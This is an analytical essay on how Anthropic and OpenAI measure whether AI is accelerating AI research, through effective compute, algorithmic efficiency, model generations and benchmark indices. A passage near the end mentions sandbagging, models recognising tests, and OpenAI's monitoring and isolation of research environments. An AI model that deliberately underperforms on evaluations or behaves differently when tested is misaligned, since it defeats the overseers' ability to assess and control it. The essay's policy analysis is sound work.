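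Effective compute also leaves out most research compute. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more compute to develop once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares.

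### Secret numbers

To apply the threshold, Anthropic needed figures for the best model in the world, which might belong to a competitor. Estimating a training run's compute from outside requires knowing the number of chips, their speed, how long the run lasted and how efficiently the developer used them. Developers rarely publish all four. For GPT-6 Astra, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports the chip count from Nvidia's chief executive and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the run the company's first on more than 100,000 chips. Without the length of the run, the range of possible compute is still wide. A three-month run uses three times the compute of a one-month run, and a threefold error in one year's figure shifts the acceleration multiplier by about 0.3.

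In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, which used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. xAI had released that model a year earlier, so at 5x a year the largest run should by then have used about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Either growth had slowed or developers had stopped revealing enough for an estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five leading developers divide their computing power between research, training and serving users, but its estimates cover whole companies, while the threshold depends on a single model. The gain from a competitor's unpublished methods is even harder to estimate.

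Using the world's best model also weakened the link between the measure and the risk that Anthropic wanted to control. If AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research while a competitor had the best model, the measure would not have shown the speedup until Anthropic's models took the lead.

### Buying a speedup

Much of the normal growth in effective compute comes from money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. By the logarithmic formula, that is about a quarter of Anthropic's 35x baseline pace. Epoch AI attributes 40% of the growth in training compute among the ten largest models to the use of more chips, and 48% among the five largest. In a separate estimate, it attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

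The threshold opened by describing an ability to *cause* acceleration, but its numerical test had no rule for deciding how much of the acceleration AI had caused. The speedup AI would have to produce therefore depended on how much the leading developer spent on chips. The table shows how much methods (algorithms and post-training together) would have to improve in a year for effective compute to grow 1,000x, compared with their usual 8.4x.

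| Growth in training compute that year | Improvement in methods needed | Multiple of the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000x | 3.2 |
| 2.5x | 400x | 2.8 |
| 4.2x (baseline) | 240x | 2.6 |
| 20x | 50x | 1.8 |
| 120x | 8.4x | 1.0 |

In the last row, a developer crosses the threshold with no speedup in research. A 120x rise in one year is very unlikely, but a 20x rise is easier to imagine after a period in which the best models stayed small. A rise of that size would sharply reduce how much AI had to contribute to crossing the threshold. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, so a lull followed by a catch-up was realistic.

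Slower spending would cause the opposite error. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Training runs also cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, and Epoch AI thinks this could slow the growth of training compute after 2027. If growth in training compute fell to 2.5x a year, AI could make research on methods 2.5 times as fast without crossing the threshold.

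## Can algorithmic efficiency separate better methods from bigger budgets?

One way to stop chip purchases from counting towards the threshold is to measure only algorithmic efficiency, the compute that better methods save at the same performance. If a company bought ten times as many chips but improved its methods at the usual pace, its acceleration multiplier should stay at 1x, however much better its models became.

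Efficiency is also the part of progress that research affects most directly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the growth of effective compute into better hardware (1.5x a year), more spending on hardware (2.5x) and better algorithms (3x). AI systems that write code and run experiments could improve algorithms within weeks, while adding chips requires factories and data centres. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI can keep speeding up software progress by itself, a limited supply of chips will not prevent dangerous capabilities from arriving suddenly.

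### Fixing a performance level and tracking the compute

The simplest way to estimate the rate has four steps:

1. Choose a level of performance, such as a score of 40 on a benchmark.
2. Find the first model that reached it and estimate its training compute.
3. Find later models that reached it with less compute than any model before them.
4. Plot their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The slope of the line is the rate.

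*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is an efficiency gain of about 40x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The newer model did much better on a test of academic knowledge after using the same amount of training compute, which works out to only 2x to 5x a year.

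Since single comparisons can differ this much, some researchers fit one equation to many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted standard samples of text. In its equation, performance depends on a model's size, the amount of its training data and its release date. The effect of the date, with size and data held equal, represents better methods. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain in efficiency of about 2.7x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8x to 6.3x.

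This result, usually rounded to 3x, became the standard figure. The 2.8x for training algorithms in Anthropic's old baseline corresponds to a halving time of eight months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. But the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. The equation also assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could seriously distort the estimate, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. When Epoch AI recalculated the interval with updated data, it widened to between 1.5x and 64x.

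### Frontier and catch-up efficiency

The four-step method measures *catch-up efficiency*, how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after some model has first reached it. *Frontier efficiency* is how much new methods improve the best models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up efficiency is easier to measure because the models being compared already exist. Measuring frontier efficiency, like measuring effective compute, requires extrapolating how the old methods would perform at scales where nobody has tried them.

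Efficiency probably improves faster during catch-up than at the frontier. Developers who are catching up know the target is reachable, can often copy published methods, and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities and used about 3% of its training compute. The apparent 33x gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also cannot take a developer beyond the larger model's capabilities.

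An acceleration threshold concerns how soon new capabilities arrive, so the relevant measure is frontier efficiency. Catch-up efficiency matters more for how soon other developers can copy those capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of 3x to 60x a year and warns that progress at such rates could eventually make it infeasible to govern AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

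MIRI got its 60x catch-up figure by applying the four-step method to models from 2023 to 2025, at levels five points apart on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x a year, with a median of 16x. The mean was about 60x when levels with better data got more weight.

The 30,000x figure should not be taken literally. The first model at that level was xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less estimated compute. Methods did not improve tenfold in that week. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggested that the results depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, but withdrew the claim because removing them lowered the mean only to 44x and left the median at 16x. A harder problem to fix is that the method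 scores reasoning models at their highest effort but counts only their training compute, so some of the apparent savings are compute moved from training to use. MIRI's overall estimate for catch-up is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the frontier instead, scoring models with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate how much extra compute raises that score when methods stay the same, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, scores rose by 0.168 points each time training compute grew by a factor of *e*, about 2.7x.

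With that number, they could subtract the effect of growing compute from the rise in the best models' scores. They estimated that better methods had added the remaining 0.297 points a year. This is equivalent to multiplying compute by *e* to the power 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 6x, each year.

The estimate depends heavily on the conversion rate, which comes from only twelve models, all made by one company. The original Llama family gives 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Extra compute raised scores less in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the frontier's rise is attributed to better methods. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates run from 1x to 50x. Tracking the models with the most efficient methods, instead of those with the highest scores, raises the central estimate to 9x.

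### The estimates are further apart than a doubling

Newer work has not narrowed the range. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, allowing for differences between developers. They found that methods common to the whole field became 7.5x more efficient between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5x a year measured between the midpoints of the two parts.

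They also found that efficiency varied widely between models from the same developer. After adjusting for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41x as efficient as one at the 10th. At 3.5x a year, that gap equals about three years of progress, so a company that judged its pace by one unusually efficient release could greatly overestimate it.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli pools four estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth and gets about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. He focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. In his model of whether AI could keep accelerating its own development, this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than the other five inputs together.

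| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year | Range | Twice that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 1.8x–6.3x | 9x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | frontier models | 6x | 1x–50x | 36x |
| MIRI, 2025 | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 60x (mean) | 2x–200x around its own 20x | 256x or 3,600x |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | methods shared across the field | about 3.5x | not given as a yearly rate | 12x |
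| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026 | mainly running models | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x | 6.3x |
| Epoch AI, informal best guess | all training | 10x | 2x–50x | 100x |

The pace of efficiency gains doubles if they rise from 3x to 9x a year, but both rates fall within the 1x–50x range of uncertainty around a single estimate for frontier models.

Mixing methods makes this worse. If a company took its baseline from the 2024 study (3x) and measured its current pace with MIRI's median (16x), it would report a multiplier of log 16 ÷ log 3, or 2.5, even if its pace had not changed. With MIRI's mean, the multiplier would be 3.7.

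Using the same method for both periods removes much of the error. Suppose the best models used to gain 0.55 points a year on the Rosetta Stone scale and now gain 0.85, while training compute has grown 4.5x a year throughout. Efficiency used to grow 3.5x a year if we use the conversion rate from Llama 2, or 22x a year if we use the one from Llama 3.1. But the multiplier on that pace is 2.2 with the Llama 2 rate and 1.8 with the Llama 3.1 rate, because the uncertain conversion rate affects both the old pace and the new one. A company can therefore measure a speedup in efficiency growth much more accurately than the growth rate itself, though in this example the two multipliers still fall on opposite sides of a 2x threshold.

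Companies also have better data than outside researchers. They know their own training compute, including the post-training compute that almost all public estimates leave out, and they can retrain old designs to check the curve. The remaining difficulty is that efficiency may not be as independent of spending as the metric requires.

### Do better methods need bigger budgets?

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models to compare the LSTM, a design common before 2017, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29x as much to reach a higher level.

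A developer that keeps the same design and trains larger and larger models will record rising efficiency relative to the LSTM without discovering anything. The researchers extrapolated their curves to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. All the other improvements they measured or took from the literature combined to give about 2.6x over the eleven years.

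Measured algorithmic efficiency can rise because of a bigger compute budget alone, which is the problem the metric was meant to solve. In one calculation, the design of the models stays fixed while training compute grows about 4x a year, and efficiency relative to the LSTM still rises by about 63% a year. If the same curve held and a company increased its compute growth to 16x a year, measured efficiency would grow about 2.7x a year. That is two years of growth at the old rate in one year (1.63 squared is about 2.7), so the company would reach a 2x threshold by buying chips, without improving the design of its models.

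The result also depends on the method used for comparison. The models in that calculation use a *mixture-of-experts* design, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. They are 2x as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale, so this advantage does not grow. The baseline growth factor is therefore 1x, which has a logarithm of zero, and a speedup cannot be calculated as a multiple of zero. A threshold based on efficiency would have to name the old method that developers must compare against.

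The evidence for this strong dependence on scale is limited. The largest Transformer tested had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers extrapolated from there to far larger training runs. Their study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues found that growth in compute could account for the whole rise in top scores in their data, which end with GPT-4.5. GPT-5 later did better on many tasks with probably less training compute, so scale probably doesn't explain that improvement.

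If algorithmic efficiency rose 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet Epoch AI points out that the two designs are not very different. It argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, including text written by other models and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data. A company that doubled its data budget could raise its measured efficiency with no help from AI and no extra chips.

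Finding new methods also takes compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances, ran small tests and concluded that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances. If experiments limit the pace of research, as in the labour-and-compute formula, more chips bring better methods sooner. So does hiring, and OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3x a year. An efficiency threshold would remove the largest and most direct effect of spending, bigger training runs, but it would still need a rule for attributing gains to their causes.

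A company could reduce the effect of scale by running its tests at a fixed size. Every few months, it would use its newest methods to train a model with the same amount of compute, then check how much compute a fixed older method would need to match that model. Buying chips for larger training runs would no longer change the result. But the test would miss methods that work only at larger scales. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, although it became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A test fixed at GPT-2's size could therefore have shown little or no gain from reasoning training.

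## Can a model generation serve as the unit of progress?

OpenAI measures progress by the time it takes to get from one major model to its successor, which avoids estimates of compute and efficiency. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses this measure in the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI defines as either being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or causing a generational improvement "(e.g., from OpenAI o1 to OpenAI o3)" in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speedup a lagging indicator, since nobody can confirm the speedup until the faster models have arrived. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet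 a Critical standard.

A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when its effect on researchers' output equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. The specific requirement at this level is stronger security. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noted that a model can give that much help in total without being able to do the assistant's job. He also asked why the comparison starts in 2024, since he thought OpenAI was already very close to High in April 2025 against a 2021 baseline.

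OpenAI has been planning to replace these definitions, and in August 2026 it said that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new version does not seem to have appeared by mid-November, when OpenAI still rated models as High or Critical in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the April 2025 wording is probably still in force. Under that wording, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model released with it, does not meet the threshold.

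### How far is High from Critical?

A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a rough idea of how much coding agents were helping researchers by October 2026. It asked researchers what they would trade to keep their best agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

If 60% of a team with agents works as fast as the whole team would without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7x. One assistant for every researcher would double labour if the assistants were as productive as the researchers, and raise it by less if they were not. OpenAI was therefore close to High by this measure, which fits its rating of GPT-6.2 Astra a few weeks later and thezvi's guess in 2025 that one strong assistant per researcher would speed up work by 50% to 100%.

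The two answers together also give a value for *a*, the exponent that converts labour into research speed. If losing 40% of its people slows a team as much as losing 30% of its compute, then

0.6^a = 0.7^(1 − a)

and *a* is about 0.41. Doubling labour would then make research about 1.3x as fast. Making it five times as fast with the same compute would take about 50x the labour.

This evidence is weak, because people tend to overrate their tools and the two medians may come from different people. But other plausible exponents also put the thresholds far apart. A fivefold speedup takes 25x the labour if *a* is 0.5 and more than 200x if *a* is 0.3. In the stricter version of the formula, where extra labour cannot make up for missing compute, no amount of labour would be enough.

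### Dating the step from o1 to o3

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a generation at five times the 2024 pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. It does not say which dates it counted, and both models in its example, o1 and o3, have two possible dates. OpenAI released an early version of o1, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December but did not release it until 16 April 2025, the day after it published the framework.

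The last column of the table assumes that a future generation takes exactly four weeks.

| Start | End | Gap | One-fifth of the gap | Multiplier at four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released | o3 announced | 99 days | 20 days | 3.5 |
| o1-preview released | o3 released | 216 days | 43 days | 7.7 |
| o1 released | o3 announced | 15 days | 3 days | 0.5 |
| o1 released | o3 released | 132 days | 26 days | 4.7 |

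The time allowed for a generation ranges from three days to just over six weeks. The three-day figure can be ignored because it comes from comparing a finished product with the announcement of a model that was four months from release. The other three figures still differ by up to a factor of 2.2, so a generation that took four weeks would pass a 5x test on one pair of dates and fail it on the other two.

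The gap between the two full releases is the closest to 20 weeks, at just under 19, so OpenAI probably had that pair in mind. However, 106 of those 132 days fall in 2025, while the threshold refers to progress in 2024. The first public appearances of o1 and o3 were both in 2024, 14 weeks apart. With that baseline, a generation would have to take less than three weeks to meet the threshold, rather than four.

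OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by writing "20 weeks" into the threshold, but it would still need to say which dates mark the start and end of each later generation.

### What counts as a generation?

A model generation is an appealing unit because it needs no technical estimate. Anyone can measure the time between two releases, while effective compute depends on secret budgets and an uncertain curve. The o1–o3 example also refers to a jump in ability that people had noticed. A generation includes every source of improvement, including those that compute-based measures handle badly, such as better data and reinforcement learning. It also fits the work of safety teams, who need to test each new model and perhaps build new safeguards for it.

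These advantages depend on the steps being about the same size. If a company goes from releasing a model every 20 weeks to releasing one every four weeks, but each new model brings only a fifth of the old improvement, its releases come five times as often while its rate of progress stays the same. OpenAI guards against this by counting only "equivalent" progress. But to judge whether a step is equivalent, someone has to measure how much better o3 was than o1 and how much better the new model is than its predecessor. That measurement would then be the real progress metric, and a generation would just be a name for a certain amount of progress.

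Releases can also become more frequent for reasons other than AI doing research. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published with the policy, that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. Counting releases could therefore have shown a speedup in 2025 even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

The company also chooses the model names. OpenAI skipped the name o2, which is also the name of a mobile network, so going from o1 to o3 was one step, not two. Its 2026 names are harder to interpret. OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-6 Astra on 1 September and the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 11 weeks later. If the step from 6 to 6.2 is a generation, OpenAI's pace was about 1.8 times the 20-week pace. If it is a minor update, the interval is very little evidence of OpenAI's pace.

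The test results do not settle which it was:

- Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.
- The security firm Irregular found no improvement in cyber ability over GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.
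- OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.
- A test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model showed a huge jump.

A company could call the same release an update to avoid the threshold or a new generation to advertise its progress.

Model tiers also make generations harder to count. In the Chrome test, the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts, well above the older and larger GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol could count as the successor to the previous Sol or as a cheaper successor to the previous Astra. OpenAI also updated the Sol tier on 7 October (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026), just under six weeks before GPT-6.2 Sol's system card. Counting that interval as a generation would put OpenAI at 3.4 times its 2024 pace.

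Release dates can also be misleading because a company can use a new model to speed up its research before releasing it. Suppose OpenAI finished a generation every four weeks but released only every third one. Outsiders who counted each release as one generation would see one every 12 weeks and estimate a speedup of 1.7x instead of 5x. OpenAI does test significant agents that it uses only internally, but it does not specify in its threshold whether a generation ends with the last day of training, the first internal use or the public release.

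Safety delays also affect the multiplier. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If a pause of that length fell within a four-week generation, the generation would take six weeks and the multiplier would drop from 5 to 3.3. The models' ability to speed up research, which the threshold is meant to detect, would be unchanged.

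### Would a fivefold threshold come too late?

Critics argue that the Critical threshold comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI can weaken its safeguards if a competitor does.

The argument that the condition would be met late rests mostly on arithmetic. If "several months" means six, a company that jumps straight from the 2024 pace to five times that pace makes two and a half years of 2024-pace progress before it meets the condition, about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If it means three, the company makes a year and a quarter of progress, or about three steps the size of the one from o1 to o3. At twice the 2024 pace, six months would bring only one year of progress.

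Acceleration would probably be gradual, so the threshold would be reached even later. If the pace rose steadily from 1x to 5x over a year, the company would make three years of progress in that year, before the several months began. The pace might also keep rising beyond 5x.

Analyzing the 2025 framework, thezvi called the lagging indicator "way too late". He estimated that OpenAI would notice the speedup only after three or four generations, when a company that started with GPT-6 might already have GPT-9 or GPT-10. That number of generations is right for a three-month wait, but the GPT names probably overstate the progress, because OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which took months, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took more than two years. Still, even progress equal to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be a lot to discover afterwards.

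OpenAI does not have to wait for the lagging indicator, though. Its policy is to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and to require extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. In August 2026 it applied this approach to cybersecurity, pausing some work on Astra when it thought the model might be Critical. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

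Doing the same for self-improvement would be harder, because OpenAI has published less about how it would recognise a model approaching Critical. The contents list of its GPT-6.2 system card includes Critical evaluations for biology and cybersecurity, but only High evaluations and some additional assessments for self-improvement. OpenAI has also not defined a "superhuman research-scientist agent". By its own estimates, in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. An agent could become superhuman at some parts of research long before others, and OpenAI does not specify in the threshold which parts matter.

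### Can anyone measure it?

Some critics suspect that a fivefold speedup could be smaller than the measurement error, citing the wide error range of the 2024 estimate of algorithmic efficiency. This part of the criticism is weak because the threshold does not mention algorithmic efficiency, and much of the error cancels out when a company measures both periods in the same way. A fivefold speedup is also easier to distinguish from ordinary variation than a twofold one.

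A bigger problem is that OpenAI has not said how large a generational improvement is, how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent or how long "several months" lasts. Two assessors could therefore get different speedups for a model that came out four weeks after the last one, without either making an error. One might judge the improvement to be as large as the step from o1 to o3 and count the roughly 19 weeks between those models' full releases, which gives 4.7x. The other might judge it to be 60% as large and count the 14 weeks between their first appearances, which gives 2.1x.

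The threshold would still work in an extreme case. If a company released a model every week, each improving on the last as much as o3 improved on o1, nobody would seriously dispute that it had crossed the threshold. But near 5x, whether a company had crossed it would depend on who was judging, and OpenAI judges its own models.

An outside assessor could help with that, but thezvi's account of the GPT-6.2 system card lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity and none for self-improvement. Some critics also want a numerical threshold, such as a halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months.

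The clause about competitors affects the required safeguards, not when a model counts as Critical. If another developer creates a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm this, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These are real limits, but except for the announcement, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Confirmation would also be difficult for self-improvement, because a competitor could use such a model internally without telling anyone.

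### The case for a high threshold

A company that commits to halting development has good reason to avoid false alarms. A lucky research result, a new training method or an unusual release schedule could produce a twofold change, and a company that had to stop each time might soon abandon the policy. Any one of these alone is very unlikely to produce a fivefold speedup that lasts for months.

The lagging indicator is also hard for a model to game. OpenAI lists *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, as a risk that could invalidate its evaluations, and it found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A model might hide its research skills in an evaluation, but OpenAI would still notice if much better models began to arrive every four weeks. The indicator therefore works best as a backup, and thezvi writes that he was told OpenAI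 sees it that way.

As a backup, the generation measure can be late only if something else prompts action earlier. The High threshold is supposed to do part of that. OpenAI describes High as the point by which it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. OpenAI strengthened security when GPT-6.2 Astra reached High. According to Infobae, before expanding the model's use in its coding tool, the company also checked the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

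But High corresponds to progress perhaps 1.3 times as fast as normal, the lagging indicator for Critical corresponds to progress five times as fast, and there is no numerical threshold between them. If a company stayed at three times its 2024 pace, OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds would require nothing beyond what High already requires, unless someone judged one of the company's models to be a superhuman researcher.

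## Can a benchmark index show that progress has doubled its pace?

Model generations are a usable unit only if there is a way to measure how much better each model is than the last. A benchmark index does this directly because it scores every model, regardless of name or release date. Anthropic began using one in April 2026 to check whether its progress was speeding up. For the first model it checked, Claude Mythos Preview, it measured a speedup of between 1.9x and 4.3x but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold.

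### How the index combines many tests

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly every question right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI) on one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. Suppose 20 models take tests A and B, and all do worse on B. B is probably the harder test, so Epoch AI can compare a new model that took only B with an old model that took only A.

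From the scores alone, Epoch AI estimates a capability for every model, and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark. One formula connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50%. A benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

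The formula uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, so Epoch AI had to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It did so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### The speedup of 2024

Epoch AI has looked for past changes of pace in the index by taking the highest score any model had reached by each date and fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that this best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives slopes of about 8 points a year before the breakpoint and about 15 after, a ratio of 1.9.

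By this measure, AI progress had nearly doubled its pace before AI did much AI research. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, both the work of human researchers. A company that used this index without a rule for deciding what caused the speedup could have come close to declaring in 2024 that it had crossed a 2x threshold.

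The estimate of a 90% speedup in April 2024 is less precise than it sounds. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the breakpoint. A fit that allows exactly one breakpoint assigns the change to a single date even if the real change was gradual, which Epoch AI names as a limit of its method. Epoch AI also extended the data back to December 2021 and advises caution with scores from before 2023. If the index overrates the earliest models, the old pace was faster than 8 points a year and the speedup was smaller.

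In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI fitted a wider range of curves to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of a speedup since 2023 in three of the measures, including the index. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

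In 2024, the best public score made a one-off jump and also began to rise faster. A fit with two connected lines cannot separate these changes, so it counts some of the jump as part of the later slope. According to Epoch AI, the score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, with no second change of pace.

### Anthropic's version of the index

The Mythos Preview system card introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), Anthropic's own version of the index. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets are only loosely connected and AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

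The company needed a new measure because its old one could no longer rule out a large speedup. It had relied on a set of automated research tasks, and a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up research much. But Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the best human results on all of them.

The index has the same role of ruling acceleration out. If overall capabilities are not improving faster than before, AI cannot be speeding them up. If they are improving faster, Anthropic has to investigate why. It computes the slope ratio in four steps:

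1. Score every Anthropic model, using the setting in which it does best.
2. Keep only the models that scored higher than all earlier Anthropic models.
3. Choose a past model as the breakpoint, and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic did this using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as a breakpoint. The page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* transcribes the results from the legend of Anthropic's chart.

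| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The old pace is about 15 points a year in every row, so the ratios differ almost entirely because of the later slope. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, the later slope depends on one new model, which Anthropic announced 61 days later. A ratio of 4.28x would mean that the company made more than eight months of progress at the old pace in those two months. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score one month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9x. The other two breakpoints use windows of about four and six months, so they are less sensitive to a single date, and both put the speedup very close to 2x.

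Anthropic also tested how much the result depended on its data. It refitted the index 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and tried removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood on each past release date, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. It concluded that progress had sped up, but that the size of the speedup varied significantly with the data and the method. It was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include.

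### Why Anthropic did not call it a doubling

The test at the time was whether automating AI research had compressed two years of progress into one. A slope ratio near 2 could not rule that out, so the decision depended on what had caused the steeper slope. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling.

The first is that people made the advances behind the jump. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. If this is right, it answers the question for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

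The second reason is that the speedup reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. This is correct, but it also means the index can never show how the newest model will affect the pace of research.

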